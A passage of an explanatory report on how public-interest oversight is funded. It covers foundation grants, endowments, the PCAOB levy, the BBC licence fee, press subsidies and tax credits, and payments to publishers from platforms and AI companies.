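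The total probably includes some grants that member foundations would have made anyway. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *After Shaky Start, Philanthropy Coalition's $500 Million Local News Effort Takes Shape* noted that the network takes credit for grants its members make themselves. Still, 80 percent of the funders who answered the 2026 survey said they had increased their spending since joining.

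Newsrooms also received less than half of the money directly. Press Forward's *Two Years of Catalytic Support for Local News* (2025) breaks down the first $405 million: $146.9 million went to news outlets, $230.3 million to organisations that support them, and $28 million elsewhere. About half of the support organisations' share went to bodies that pass money on or place reporters in newsrooms, so more than $146.9 million reached journalism. The rest of their share paid for work such as research, training and advocacy.

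When Press Forward invited small newsrooms to apply for grants, it received 931 proposals and funded 205, most with $100,000 each, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Press Forward Awards $20 Million to 205 Local News Outlets*. A representative of one of the lead funders had already said that the funder's extra $150 million over five years was "not going to be even close to enough", in a talk transcribed in ISOJ's *Press Forward* (2024).

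The network is now trying loans too. A $21 million fund will lend to outlets that banks would probably turn down. *MacArthur, Knight back $21M investment fund for local news* (Fischer, 2026) describes the fund as part of a wider search for alternatives to grants. Each repayment can finance another loan, but a newsroom can repay only if the money raises its income. Hiring a fundraiser might do that, while paying for an investigation usually would not.

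### The Guardian

The *Guardian*, a British newspaper, leaves its website open to everyone and asks readers to contribute. In the year to March 2025, its parent company's revenue was about £276 million, including about £107 million from digital readers. The company still spent about £24 million more than it took in. The Scott Trust, which has owned the paper since 1936, can cover such gaps from an endowment of about £1.3 billion.

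Much of that endowment came from classified advertising. The company owned a large share of Auto Trader, a car listings business whose profits helped to support the newspaper, and sold its remaining stake in 2014 for about £600 million. The *Guardian* thus turned its cross-subsidy into capital while it could still find a buyer. American publishers mostly kept their classifieds until Craigslist had taken the customers. Few oversight bodies own an asset that valuable.

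AI answers could reduce the *Guardian*'s income from readers, as they could Wikipedia's donations, but the endowment does not depend on visits.

### How much capital an endowment needs

Suppose an oversight body spends 1 million a year. If its investments earn 7 percent in an average year and prices rise 3 percent, it can spend 4 percent of the fund annually and reinvest the rest of the earnings so that the fund keeps pace with prices. It therefore needs an endowment of 25 million, which is 1 million divided by 0.04. In the first year the fund earns 1.75 million and pays out 1 million. The remaining 0.75 million raises the fund to 25.75 million and the next payment to 1.03 million.

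In practice, a fund's returns vary from year to year. If a market fall cut the fund's value by 30 percent, a 4 percent payment would be only 0.7 million. Salaries also tend to rise faster than prices. If the cost of the work grew 4 percent a year while the payment grew 3 percent, the fund would cover about 82 percent of the cost after 20 years.

The same calculation for real budgets gives large numbers:

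| Organisation | Yearly spending | Capital needed at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Median INN newsroom | $449,000 | $11.2 million |
| ProPublica | $51.3 million | $1.28 billion |
| Wikimedia Foundation | $191 million | $4.8 billion |

ProPublica has reserves of $70.9 million, which could keep it going for more than 16 months with no income. As a permanent endowment, the same money would pay for 5.5 percent of its budget each year. The main argument against endowments for newsrooms is that they pay for so little reporting each year relative to their size. A gift of $1 million could pay for four investigations like the probation series now. If endowed, it would provide $40,000 a year and take more than five years to pay for one.

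The Wikimedia Endowment, which supports Wikipedia and its sister sites, started in 2016 with a target of $100 million in ten years and reached it in five. By 2024 it held about $140 million. Withdrawing 4 percent a year would provide $5.6 million, or 3 percent of the Wikimedia Foundation's annual spending. That would cover the hosting bill of about $3 million, so the endowment could probably keep the encyclopedia online in an emergency, but without most of the engineers and lawyers who support its editors.

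A small endowment can be enough to support a free reference work such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Unpaid scholars write and referee its entries. In the early 2000s its editors needed a lasting way to pay a small staff without charging for access. They asked university libraries, which would have been the main subscribers, to contribute about $3 million to a permanent fund, and Stanford committed to raising a little over $1 million more. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, added matching money.

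Libraries could use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy without contributing to its endowment, but many contributed, partly because library consortia organised the appeal and Stanford promised to return the money if the project ended. Libraries could also compare a single payment with the subscriptions they would otherwise have paid every year. At 4 percent, an endowment of $4.1 million yields about $165,000 a year, which pays for one or two people. That income is useful only because universities already pay the salaries of most authors and referees, the same cross-subsidy that supports peer review.

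### When grants end

Most nonprofit newsrooms have no such capital and have to raise their budget again every year. MacArthur Foundation's *Local News* describes a local news programme that runs only until 2028, when Press Forward's original five years also end. If a newsroom with the median budget lost a $100,000 grant, it would have to find new funding for more than a fifth of its spending.

Sales, advertising and memberships covered only a quarter to a third of the cost of digital nonprofit newsrooms, according to a study for the Wyncote Foundation described in Medill Local News Initiative's *Searching for sustainability* (2026). Funders often hope that newsrooms will learn to support themselves, but these newsrooms need business staff to raise more money and can't afford to hire them. Mark Fuerst, who co-wrote the study, told the initiative that foundations would not be able to "walk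 away", although he expected the money to come increasingly from local givers.

Political shocks can also raise or lower donations. Congress cancelled $1.1 billion of support for public broadcasting in July 2025, and several stations then had their best fundraising year ever. Poynter's *Nonprofit news* summarises an October 2026 article that credited "rage giving" and foundations with preventing widespread closures, but added that many stations remained vulnerable. In INN's survey, 36 percent of newsrooms said that the political climate had reduced their charitable income in 2025. What Works reports that Metzger expects public broadcasters to compete with other non-profits for the same grants within two to five years.

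Radio stations in small places have fewer people to ask for donations when they lose federal money than a station in Pittsburgh does. KOTZ, a station in Kotzebue, Alaska, got about 40 percent of its budget from the federal government and is the only local news source for roughly 6,000 people.

### What donors choose to fund

Press Forward asked its funders in 2025 what influenced their grants. Equal access to news and civic participation ranked highest, and 78 percent rated each very important. Only 50 percent said the same about holding powerful institutions to account, and 38 percent about coverage of subjects that matched their own mission. These answers are self-reported. In the same survey, 43 percent said their journalism grants supported their other priorities, and 63 percent made grants for reporting on particular topics.

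A grant can shape coverage without anyone interfering in a story. If a health foundation pays for a health reporter and nobody offers to pay for a county courthouse reporter, the newsroom will cover health. The foundation made that choice, even if the editors agree that health matters more. General grants leave the choice to the newsroom, and they made up 52 percent of the Press Forward grants analysed in 2025.

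Newsrooms try to keep donors away from editorial decisions. The Texas Tribune, for example, has a published rule that only its journalists make them. Such rules can't stop an editor from thinking about next year's grant, and a newsroom with five major donors has more reason to worry than one with 80,000 supporters. Tracy Baim, who runs Press Forward's Chicago chapter, said the risk of being accused of influencing coverage had kept some foundations from giving (Gamboa, 2026, *Press Forward completes nearly $600M in journalism investments about 2 years early*). Her chapter pools foundations' money for shared projects, which puts some distance between each funder and the newsroom.

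Donors also decide where the money goes. Metzger found that 98 percent of the money from the 10,000 largest journalism grants of the past five years, worth more than $1.1 billion in total, went to organisations in metropolitan areas, though about 14 percent of Americans live elsewhere. The 98 percent figure overstates the neglect of rural areas because it includes national newsrooms that have city offices but also cover rural places. Still, Press Forward's records show a similar imbalance. The funders whose grants it could trace gave $26.3 million in Pennsylvania, which has a long-established journalism foundation, and $100,000 in South Carolina, or about two cents per resident.

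### What gifts can sustain

Donations work well for oversight that costs the same however many people benefit from it. One ProPublica investigation can change a national policy, and one philosophy encyclopedia can serve every university, so a few thousand donors can cover the cost for everyone. It also helps if donors know the organisation's name, or if volunteers do most of the work and the money only has to pay for coordination. Donations work less well for a little-known software package, which also lacks spare volunteers.

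Local reporting is harder to fund this way, because a reporter who reads one county's contracts does not help the next county. Suppose a reporter costs $100,000 a year, including expenses and an editor's time. One for each of the 238 American counties without local news would cost $23.8 million a year, and a permanent fund paying out 4% a year would need $595 million to cover that. Press Forward's members have invested almost exactly that much since 2023. The fund would not cover the more than 1,500 counties that have only one source of local news.

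## Public money and compulsory levies

Donors choose what to support, and few choose an obscure software package or a county without a newspaper. A government can make people pay even if they have never thought about the work. But politicians then set the budgets of the bodies that oversee them, as they do for US state auditors. The danger depends largely on who sets the amount of funding and how many votes it takes to cancel it.

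### The fee that pays for audit inspections

The accounting support fee is the closest thing to an automatic replacement for a lost cross-subsidy. It supplies most of the budget of the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created the fee and the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also stopped auditors from selling most consulting to companies they audit.

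The PCAOB draws up a budget each year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it, must approve both the budget and the fee. The fee cannot exceed the PCAOB's recoverable costs, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). Each company pays in proportion to its average monthly market value. Brokers and dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, joined the scheme after 2010 and pay in proportion to their net capital, according to the Federal Register's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Approving Proposed Board Funding Final Rules* (2011). Under the 2011 rules, ordinary companies worth $75 million or less owe nothing.

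The PCAOB's fee for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which companies pay $280.3 million, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. The companies' share is about 1.5 percent of the $18.7 billion that SEC-registered companies paid for their audits in 2025. If the paying companies were worth a combined $70 trillion, one worth $10 billion would owe about $40,000 and one worth $100 million about $400. When the first bills went out, the 1,000 largest companies paid 87 percent of the total, and almost two-thirds of the 8,500 or so companies on the list owed $1,000 or less, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*.

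The PCAOB sets the total levy first and then divides it among companies, so its income doesn't depend on how many of them pay. If companies making up a fifth of the market's value left the stock exchange, the rest would each pay 25 percent more and the PCAOB would receive the same amount. Its income also doesn't depend on selling anything that AI could provide more cheaply. But a levy like this needs a list of payers. Listed companies already file reports with the SEC, but nobody keeps a register of the companies that use a given open-source package.

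### What politicians did to the PCAOB

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, move its duties to the SEC and bar the SEC from collecting the fee. Republicans had put the measure in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. But under the Senate's Byrd Rule, a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental needs 60 of 100 votes. On June 19 the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the PCAOB provision needed 60 votes, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd Rule wall in Senate* (2025), and it dropped out of the bill.

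The way Congress had funded the PCAOB helped save it from abolition. In a letter on the CFA Institute's website, academics and former board members argued that funding the regulator had no effect on the federal deficit. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that abolition would save $771 million, because companies that no longer paid the fee would report higher profits and pay more tax. The signatories called these savings illusory, since the SEC would have to collect similar fees to do the same work.

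The PCAOB's funding is not fully separate from the federal budget. The automatic spending cuts that Congress enacted in 2011 also apply to the PCAOB, which had to hold back $20.6 million in 2026, although it can use the money a year later. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) quotes SEC chair Paul Atkins as saying that the fee "functions as a tax".

The SEC could do by itself much of what the Senate had blocked, because it appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. It replaced all but one of the board's members. The budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and the fee fell 18 percent. The board expected to end 2026 with 817 staff, down from 864 (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*). It has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves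 five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be 12 percent less than in 2025. In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

Enforcement fell more sharply than funding. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 cases against auditors before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five after she left, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The cases completed under Williams accounted for $17.3 million of that year's $17.6 million in penalties. Enforcement often slows when a regulator changes leaders, so one half-year is weak evidence of the new board's intentions.

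The inspection results are harder to interpret. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the Big Four audits it inspected in 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend implied a rate of 14 to 17 percent for 2025, and puts the odds of such a drop occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years. The PCAOB published a study of the reasons when results improved the year before, but it has not done so this time. It also issued the reports months later than in 2025.

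The firms may have improved, or the board may have removed findings its inspectors proposed. The post favours the second explanation but calls it speculation, because the law keeps draft reports secret. Investors can no longer be sure whether the 8 percent figure reflects better audits or a more lenient board. The levy kept the PCAOB in existence but did not guarantee that it would be strict.

### The BBC licence fee

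With the BBC licence fee, unlike the PCAOB's levy, the British government sets the price and the BBC's income depends on how many households pay it. A household needs a licence to watch live television on any channel or anything on BBC iPlayer. The price has been £180 since April 2026 and rises with consumer prices until the BBC's present charter ends in December 2027, according to the government announcement *Cost of TV licence fee set for 2026/27*.

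Households that watch only Netflix or YouTube can lawfully stop paying the television licence fee, and many have. In the year to March 2026 the number of licences fell by 539,000 to 23.3 million, according to S&P Global (2026). Income rose by about 1 percent, from £3.84 billion to £3.88 billion, because the price had gone up by almost 3 percent, but it fell after inflation. Collecting the money cost £190 million, up from £166 million (informitv's *Television licences down by half a million* (2026)). The BBC group's deficit was £121 million.

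Evasion isn't the reason. According to the BBC's *Licence Fee Trust Statement*, it fell slightly to 11.93 percent, mainly because people were watching less of what requires a licence. By the BBC's count, 94 percent of adults use its services each month, so many must be using its radio stations and website, which need no licence. Like Wikipedia, the BBC has many users who don't pay for it, but the law requires others to. AI answers don't directly reduce licence income, but they could make the BBC's news less visible to people deciding whether a licence is worth having.

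Governments have also used their control of the fee to save themselves money. They froze it at £159 for two years of high inflation, until April 2024. Under an earlier settlement, the BBC now pays for the licences of more than a million households with someone over 75 on pension credit. This welfare spending costs the BBC almost £180 million a year, nearly as much as collecting the fee.

Ministers are deciding how to fund the BBC from 2028. Under one proposal, reported by the Sunday Times, subscribers to Netflix and similar services would also need a TV licence. More than 600,000 people signed a petition against it, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on November 30 that the government had not made a decision (Hibbs 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*). The research firm Ampere Analysis estimates that the change would raise £1.6 billion a year (Priestley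 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). That looks high, because raising that much at £180 each would take almost 9 million more licences, and only about 5 million British households lack one.

Committees in both houses of Parliament want firmer protection for the BBC. In October, a Commons committee called for a universal source of funding and an end to political appointments to the BBC's board (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026). A Lords committee had already said that any new duties must come with matching money or an admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere (UK Parliament, *Time for a "bold, confident and unapologetic" approach*, 2026).

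### Reporters for local councils

Since 2017 the BBC has used a small part of the licence fee to fund its Local Democracy Reporting Service, which now has 165 reporters covering councils and other public bodies. Local publishers employ the reporters, and all partner newsrooms in the scheme can use their stories.

The reporters have produced more than half a million stories, according to the Public Interest News Foundation's *Rethinking the BBC's Role in Local News*. That is roughly 400 a year each, or nearly two every working day. At that pace they can attend meetings and read agendas, the routine monitoring that the city of Bell lacked, but they can't spend months on one council's contracts.

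The BBC's own review found that the service had a "net positive impact on competition in local news", Charlotte Tobitt reported in Press Gazette. The review supported expanding the service with money from outside the BBC, first to cover councils more thoroughly and later to cover courts and emergency services. Independent publishers are less satisfied. Three companies, Reach, Newsquest and National World, employ 143 of the 165 reporters under contracts that run to the end of 2027, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *More than half of LDRS contracts awarded to Reach*. The foundation, which represents small publishers that would like those contracts, calls the service a sticking plaster.

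Neither the BBC nor the foundation is a neutral judge, and a count of stories doesn't show how many would have appeared anyway. NZ On Air's *LDR Year 1 Review*, which covers a similar scheme in New Zealand, gives better evidence on that point. It concluded that the reporters produced stories nobody would otherwise have written, and recommended continued support. But a large publisher can use a subsidised reporter in place of one it would have employed itself, so the net gain in Britain is probably smaller than 165 jobs.

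### Press subsidies and tax credits

Norway has subsidised newspapers directly since 1969 and Sweden since 1971. Both paid mainly by formula, using measures such as circulation and how often a paper appeared. They favoured small papers and the weaker paper in a town with two, to keep more than one newspaper in each place. A minister who disliked a paper's editorial could not easily cut its grant without changing the formula for every paper.

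The subsidies have not prevented newspaper closures or the concentration of ownership, and some companies survive only on state support, according to a study by Mikko Grönlund and colleagues summarised in *Examining New Models in Journalism Funding* (Myllylahti and Meese, 2024). This finding doesn't show how many papers would have closed without the money. A subsidy that kept a second paper open for twenty years would still count as a failure if the paper then closed.

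The evidence on editorial independence is better, though older. The media scholars Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini observed in 2004 that Scandinavian journalism became more critical of the state in the 1970s, as subsidies grew. This counts against the idea that subsidies silenced reporters, though it doesn't show that subsidies made them bolder.

Tax credits leave officials even less discretion, because any newsroom that meets the definition can claim a share of its reporters' pay. Canada's credit began at 25 percent of salaries up to C$55,000 and rose from 2023 to 35 percent of salaries up to C$85,000, raising the maximum claim per journalist from C$13,750 to C$29,750. New York set aside $30 million a year and Illinois $5 million. At Illinois's rate of $15,000 for each existing journalist, $5 million covers at most 333 jobs. New Mexico also has a credit, and speakers at a March 2026 conference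 in Paris praised all three states' schemes for winning support from both parties (Holin, Hou and Valle 2026, *Saving Journalism*).

Most of that money goes to jobs that would exist anyway. If a paper with 20 reporters is about to dismiss two, a credit of $15,000 per reporter costs the state $300,000. If the credit persuades the owner to keep everyone, the state has paid $150,000 for each job saved. Paying the two salaries directly would be cheaper, but officials would have to decide which newsrooms and reporters deserved help. A credit also cannot rescue a publisher with larger problems. SaltWire, the largest newspaper company in Atlantic Canada, sought protection from its creditors in 2024, five years after the Canadian credit began.

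Unlike circulation subsidies, a payroll credit makes a reporter cheaper relative to software, so an owner choosing between the two has a reason to keep the reporter.

### Governments as customers

In 2022 Germany's economics ministry started the Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, which contracts with maintainers for specified work on widely used open-source components. By the end of 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects, including curl, the logging tool Log4j and the operating system FreeBSD. The FreeBSD Foundation received €686,400 for work such as improving the system's security tools.

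That comes to about €390,000 per project, enough for a small team for a year or two, and the agency pays for upkeep that sponsors find dull. But its spending is less than 0.2% of the $7.7 billion that organisations worldwide are estimated to contribute to open source each year. Contracts with a list of tasks also don't suit the work that now overwhelms maintainers, because nobody can predict when security reports will arrive, and there can be ten a day. The agency has begun to address this through a fellowship that pays individual maintainers for general upkeep. It is hard to measure the agency's success, because nobody can count the break-ins that good maintenance prevents. The German parliament votes on the money every year, so maintainers cannot count on it after their contracts end.

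State laws in the US require governments to buy newspaper space for notices of matters such as budget hearings, planning applications and tenders. In 2000 the National Newspaper Association, a trade body, estimated that these notices brought community papers 5 to 10 percent of their revenue. This compulsory cross-subsidy is useful because the notices also tell residents what officials are planning.

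The duty to publish notices in newspapers is weakening because posting them on a website costs less. Since 2023 Florida has let local governments post notices on a county website instead. New Jersey moved its notices to public bodies' own websites from March 2026, after the state's largest newspaper, the *Star-Ledger*, stopped printing. Notices are easier to search online, and an AI tool could alert residents to the ones that affect their street. But newspapers lose the income, and nobody outside the government then holds a dated copy that officials cannot alter.

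Officials can also punish a newspaper by withdrawing the notices. In 2022 Delaware County, New York, stopped placing them in the *Reporter*, a local weekly, after coverage that county officials disliked, and the paper sued.

### The end of federal money for public broadcasting

Congress had tried to give public broadcasters more protection from political pressure than most of the bodies described so far have. It gave their money to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private non-profit that passed most of it to local stations, largely by formula. The law barred federal officials from controlling programmes. Congress also approved the money two years in advance, so that legislators angry about a report could not immediately cut a station's funding.

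In June 2025 President Trump, who accused public broadcasters of bias, asked Congress to cancel $1.1 billion it had already approved for them. This was two years of funding, at a cost of about $1.60 a year per American. Such a request needs only a simple majority in each house. It passed the Senate 51 to 48 and the House 216 to 213, and became law on July 24, seven weeks after Trump made it.

The corporation stopped most of its work that autumn, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. PBS, the national television service, cut its budget by 21 percent and ended its weekend news programme. Arkansas's state network decided to leave PBS in the summer of 2026 because it could no longer afford the fees of about $2.5 million a year. Penn State University gave up its station, WPSU, and the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY agreed to take it over. Foundations set up an emergency fund for the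 weakest stations. Its target was $50 million, about a tenth of one year's federal funding.

Donations have kept most stations on the air, so the harm so far has mostly been fewer programmes, fewer staff and less independence for small stations. The eventual loss may be greater, because emergency donors don't always give again.

In Wyoming, legislators from the Freedom Caucus, a hard-right group, tried to defund the state's only public broadcaster and failed, partly because it carries the state's emergency alerts, according to Holin and colleagues. The alerts have support in every party, which also protects the station's reporting on the legislature. That reporting would have had trouble winning the same support on its own.

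### When the state pays its own critics

The strongest evidence that public money can suppress critical coverage comes from Argentina. Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli compared the front pages of its four main newspapers with the government's spending on advertising in them between 1998 and 2007. When a paper received more government advertising, it gave less of its front page to government corruption scandals. The government may have been rewarding friendly papers rather than changing what they printed, but either way officials could choose who got the money, as Delaware County did.

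Formulas remove that choice, which may be why the Nordic subsidies have done better at protecting independence than at preventing closures. It also helps to separate the payer from the body under scrutiny. A council in Yorkshire has no say over the licence fee that pays a reporter to attend its meetings, whereas an American county pays directly for notices in the paper that covers it. National money is therefore less risky than local money for scrutiny of local government. It is riskier when it funds scrutiny of national politicians than of local ones, because the payer and the subject are no longer separate.

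Arm's-length boards protect an institution from a minister who tries to interfere in a particular story or case, but they do much less against a government that wants to weaken the institution itself. The PCAOB and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting both had such boards. The SEC replaced the PCAOB's board, and Congress withdrew the money that the Corporation distributed.

Multi-year funding protects an institution less than it appears to if the same majority can cancel it early. The BBC's charter has so far given it more time, since the present arrangement has lasted a decade, but all of its funding is up for negotiation at each renewal. The PCAOB's levy survived because abolishing it would have needed 60 senators, but a few SEC commissioners could still cut the regulator's budget.

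Rodney Benson, who studies media ownership at New York University, told the Paris conference that journalism needs a mixture of owners, with more public and civil-society ownership and much less that depends on the market. A mixture also limits what any one government can do to journalism. Most American public stations survived the loss of federal money because they had always had other income.

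## Payments from technology and AI companies

Some governments would rather make the companies that took publishers' advertising pay for reporters than fund them from taxes. Google and Facebook received nearly 75 percent of the C$18.4 billion spent on online advertising in Canada in 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. AI companies are newer candidates because their products answer questions with facts that publishers paid to gather.

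### Australia's bargaining code and its replacement

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code became law in February 2021. It let the treasurer designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate payments with news publishers. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week while Parliament considered the bill, and restored it after the government softened the terms.

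No treasurer designated a platform, because Google and Facebook signed deals to avoid it. Rod Sims, the former head of the competition regulator that designed the code, estimated that the deals were worth more than A$200 million a year. Large companies such as News Corp and Nine got much of the money, while Facebook refused to deal with SBS, a public broadcaster. The ABC, the national broadcaster, used its share to hire more than 50 reporters outside the big cities. Commercial publishers did not have to spend the money on reporting, and the contracts were secret, so nobody knows how many jobs the code added overall.

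In March 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, said it would not renew its deals. If the government had designated Meta, the company could have avoided paying by blocking news again, because platforms that carried no news owed nothing.

Under Australia's News Bargaining Incentive, a law passed in August 2026, platforms with more than A$250 million in Australian advertising revenue owe a levy of 2.5 percent of that revenue, whether or not they carry news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). They can reduce the levy by signing deals with at least eight news businesses. A deal with a large publisher counts at 150 percent of its value and a deal with a smaller one at 200 percent, but no single deal can offset more than a quarter of the levy.

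Suppose a platform earns A$4 billion from Australian advertising and so owes a levy of A$100 million. It could offset the whole levy by paying about A$67 million to large publishers or A$50 million to smaller ones. If it made no deals, the government would collect the full A$100 million for distribution to newsrooms. Publishers as a group could therefore receive more from a platform that refuses to bargain than from one that agrees, provided the government passes on the whole levy.

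The final version also raises the bonus that regional journalists and small publishers receive when the government distributes the money, from 10 to 20 percent, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). The White House had called an early draft "foreign extortion". According to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), the law leaves out AI platforms, so OpenAI owes nothing even if ChatGPT draws readers away from news sites. Google, however, cannot reduce its levy by replacing links with AI answers, because the levy is based on its advertising revenue.

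### Canada's fixed payment

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required Google and Meta to bargain with publishers. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and the block is still in place. Google negotiated a five-year exemption, which the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (2024), granted in return for C$100 million a year, paid to a non-profit called the Canadian Journalism Collective.

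The collective keeps C$2 million for its own costs and gives C$7 million to the public broadcaster CBC, C$30 million to other broadcasters and C$61 million to publishers, according to J-Source's *First batch of Google's $100 million is paid*. Deschamps (2025) reported for The Canadian Press that the collective estimated it would pay publishers about C$13,798 for each full-time journalist and broadcasters C$6,806 for each eligible worker. The publishers' rate is about 16 percent of a C$85,000 salary. A publisher that also claimed the maximum Canadian tax credit could recover about half of that salary.

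Google's payments to Canadian news publishers have gone to more than 400 organisations, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Google’s funding for Canadian news publishers is split* (2025). The Tyee, an online magazine with about 25 staff, got C$128,000 for rising costs and a few new projects. The Logic, a business news site with 26 staff, got C$170,000 and spent some of it on hiring journalists. Postmedia, the newspaper chain, received C$10.2 million in one round, according to Mastracci's *Postmedia Piggies Are Hogging The Funding Trough* (2026).

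Some of the smallest newsrooms got nothing. IndigiNews, which covers Indigenous communities, had just separated from its parent company, and the collective paid the former parent instead. IndigiNews's publisher estimated the loss at C$55,000, more than a month's budget. The Rover, a Montreal site that relies on freelancers, was ineligible because the rules required two full-time employees. Its two owners have since incorporated and put themselves on the payroll at minimum wage to qualify.

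There is still no good estimate of how many reporting jobs the Canadian money has saved. A Government of Canada (2025) report called a full analysis premature. Michael Geist, a law professor and longtime critic of the Act, writes in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (2026) that recipients told the auditor of the first year's spending that they had earned more before news disappeared from some social media. He does not say how many recipients said this. Legree (2026), in *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act*, reports that the collective paid out C$60 million before it had verified any applications, and that officials are trying to recover some of it.

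The cost of Meta's withdrawal is also hard to estimate. Alfred Hermida, who studies digital media at the University of British Columbia, told the Reuters Institute that news organisations had lost more than 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook. But The Tyee, which once got a fifth of its traffic from Facebook, had lost almost all of that traffic before the ban began. Newer outlets seem to have suffered more. IndigiNews spends C$16,000 to C$20,000 a year on advertisements so that Meta's users can see its stories.

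Meta may return to news without paying under the Act. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) describes a proposal, reported from one anonymous source, in which Canada would exempt Meta, which would then offer AI licences to news organisations of its choice. Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, will not discuss the talks. Unifor, the union that represents many Canadian journalists, asks him in its letter *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026) to reject any deal worth less than Google's.

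Google's C$100 million payment is only a little over 1 percent of its Canadian advertising revenue, which is roughly C$9 billion, or about half of the country's digital advertising. At Australia's rate, it would owe about C$230 million. The deal expires in 2029, and by then Google may carry far fewer of the links the Act was written to make it pay for.

### What AI companies have paid publishers

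Private licences cover some of what these laws leave out. An AI company pays for permission to train on a publisher's archive, to show the publisher's articles in answers, or both. Most prices are secret, but a few have leaked or appeared in company accounts.

| Deal | Reported price |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| Amazon and the *New York Times*, 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
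| OpenAI and the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, 2024 | At least $16 million a year |

Amazon's payment equals about 1 percent of the *New York Times*' revenue. Money like that would matter to a small newsroom, but small newsrooms rarely get an offer. Negotiating with one takes an AI company's lawyers nearly as long as negotiating with News Corp, and the company's chatbot works almost as well without a small local paper such as the *Cape Coral Breeze*. David Skok, who runs The Logic, told the Reuters Institute that AI companies were signing up some big publishers and leaving out the rest, as the platforms had done before the Online News Act. Meta has AI licences with Reuters, News Corp and *Le Monde*, among others, but none with a Canadian outlet, according to MediaPolicy.ca.

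Google has expanded its payments to publishers. It now pays those in its licensing programme for content it uses to develop AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). It also reportedly struck a secret €40 million deal with the European newspaper group Mediahuis (White, 2026, *Pay Us for Our Content*).

Court rulings have helped publishers less than headlines suggested. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Days later another judge in the same court found that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use, but added that better evidence from the plaintiffs could have changed the result. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Market Design for AI* that such case-by-case rulings leave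 both sides uncertain.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle its case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement made piracy expensive but set no price for articles that anyone can open on the web. If a newspaper received $3,000 for an investigation that cost as much as the *News and Observer*'s probation series, it would recover 1.4 percent of the cost. Even that is optimistic for small outlets, because American law allows fixed damages only for works registered in time, and many small outlets never register their articles. The lawsuits by Britannica and Thomson Reuters concern reference works, whose publishers keep selling most of their content for years.

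### Paying by the crawl or by the answer

Payment by use could bring money to outlets too small to get a licensing deal. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began testing a system called pay per crawl. A publisher sets a price per page. When an AI company's crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server sends back the price, and the crawler gets the text only if it agrees to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the publisher.

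At one cent a page, the probation series would need more than 21 million crawls to cover its cost. An AI company can copy a page once and use it in thousands of answers, so a publisher would have to charge far more for the first copy than for a page view. There are few public figures on what publishers earn from these schemes.

Paying for each answer avoids the problem of the single copy. In August 2025 Perplexity, the AI search company, set aside $42.5 million for publishers, to be shared according to how often its products used their work or sent readers to it. Koren's proposed "Spotify for open source" would divide AI subscription revenue similarly. Both schemes need usage data that the AI companies hold. In October 2026 seven publisher groups asked the EU and Canada to commit to monitoring how AI uses news, and backed a technical standard for reporting that use (Rijo 2026, *Seven publisher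 groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*).

Investigations would probably earn little even with perfect data on which articles AI answers use. Suppose an AI company pays a cent for each answer that draws on an article. If 5 million people ask how long a passport renewal takes, the publisher of a good guide earns $50,000. If 5,000 residents ask about their county's road contracts, the newspaper that spent six months investigating them earns $50. The newspaper may not get even that if the chatbot cites another outlet's rewritten version.

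So payment by use would mainly reward publishers for the service articles that AI answers have hurt. That could rebuild the old cross-subsidy, in which passport guides helped pay for investigations, but only at publishers that choose to spend the money that way.

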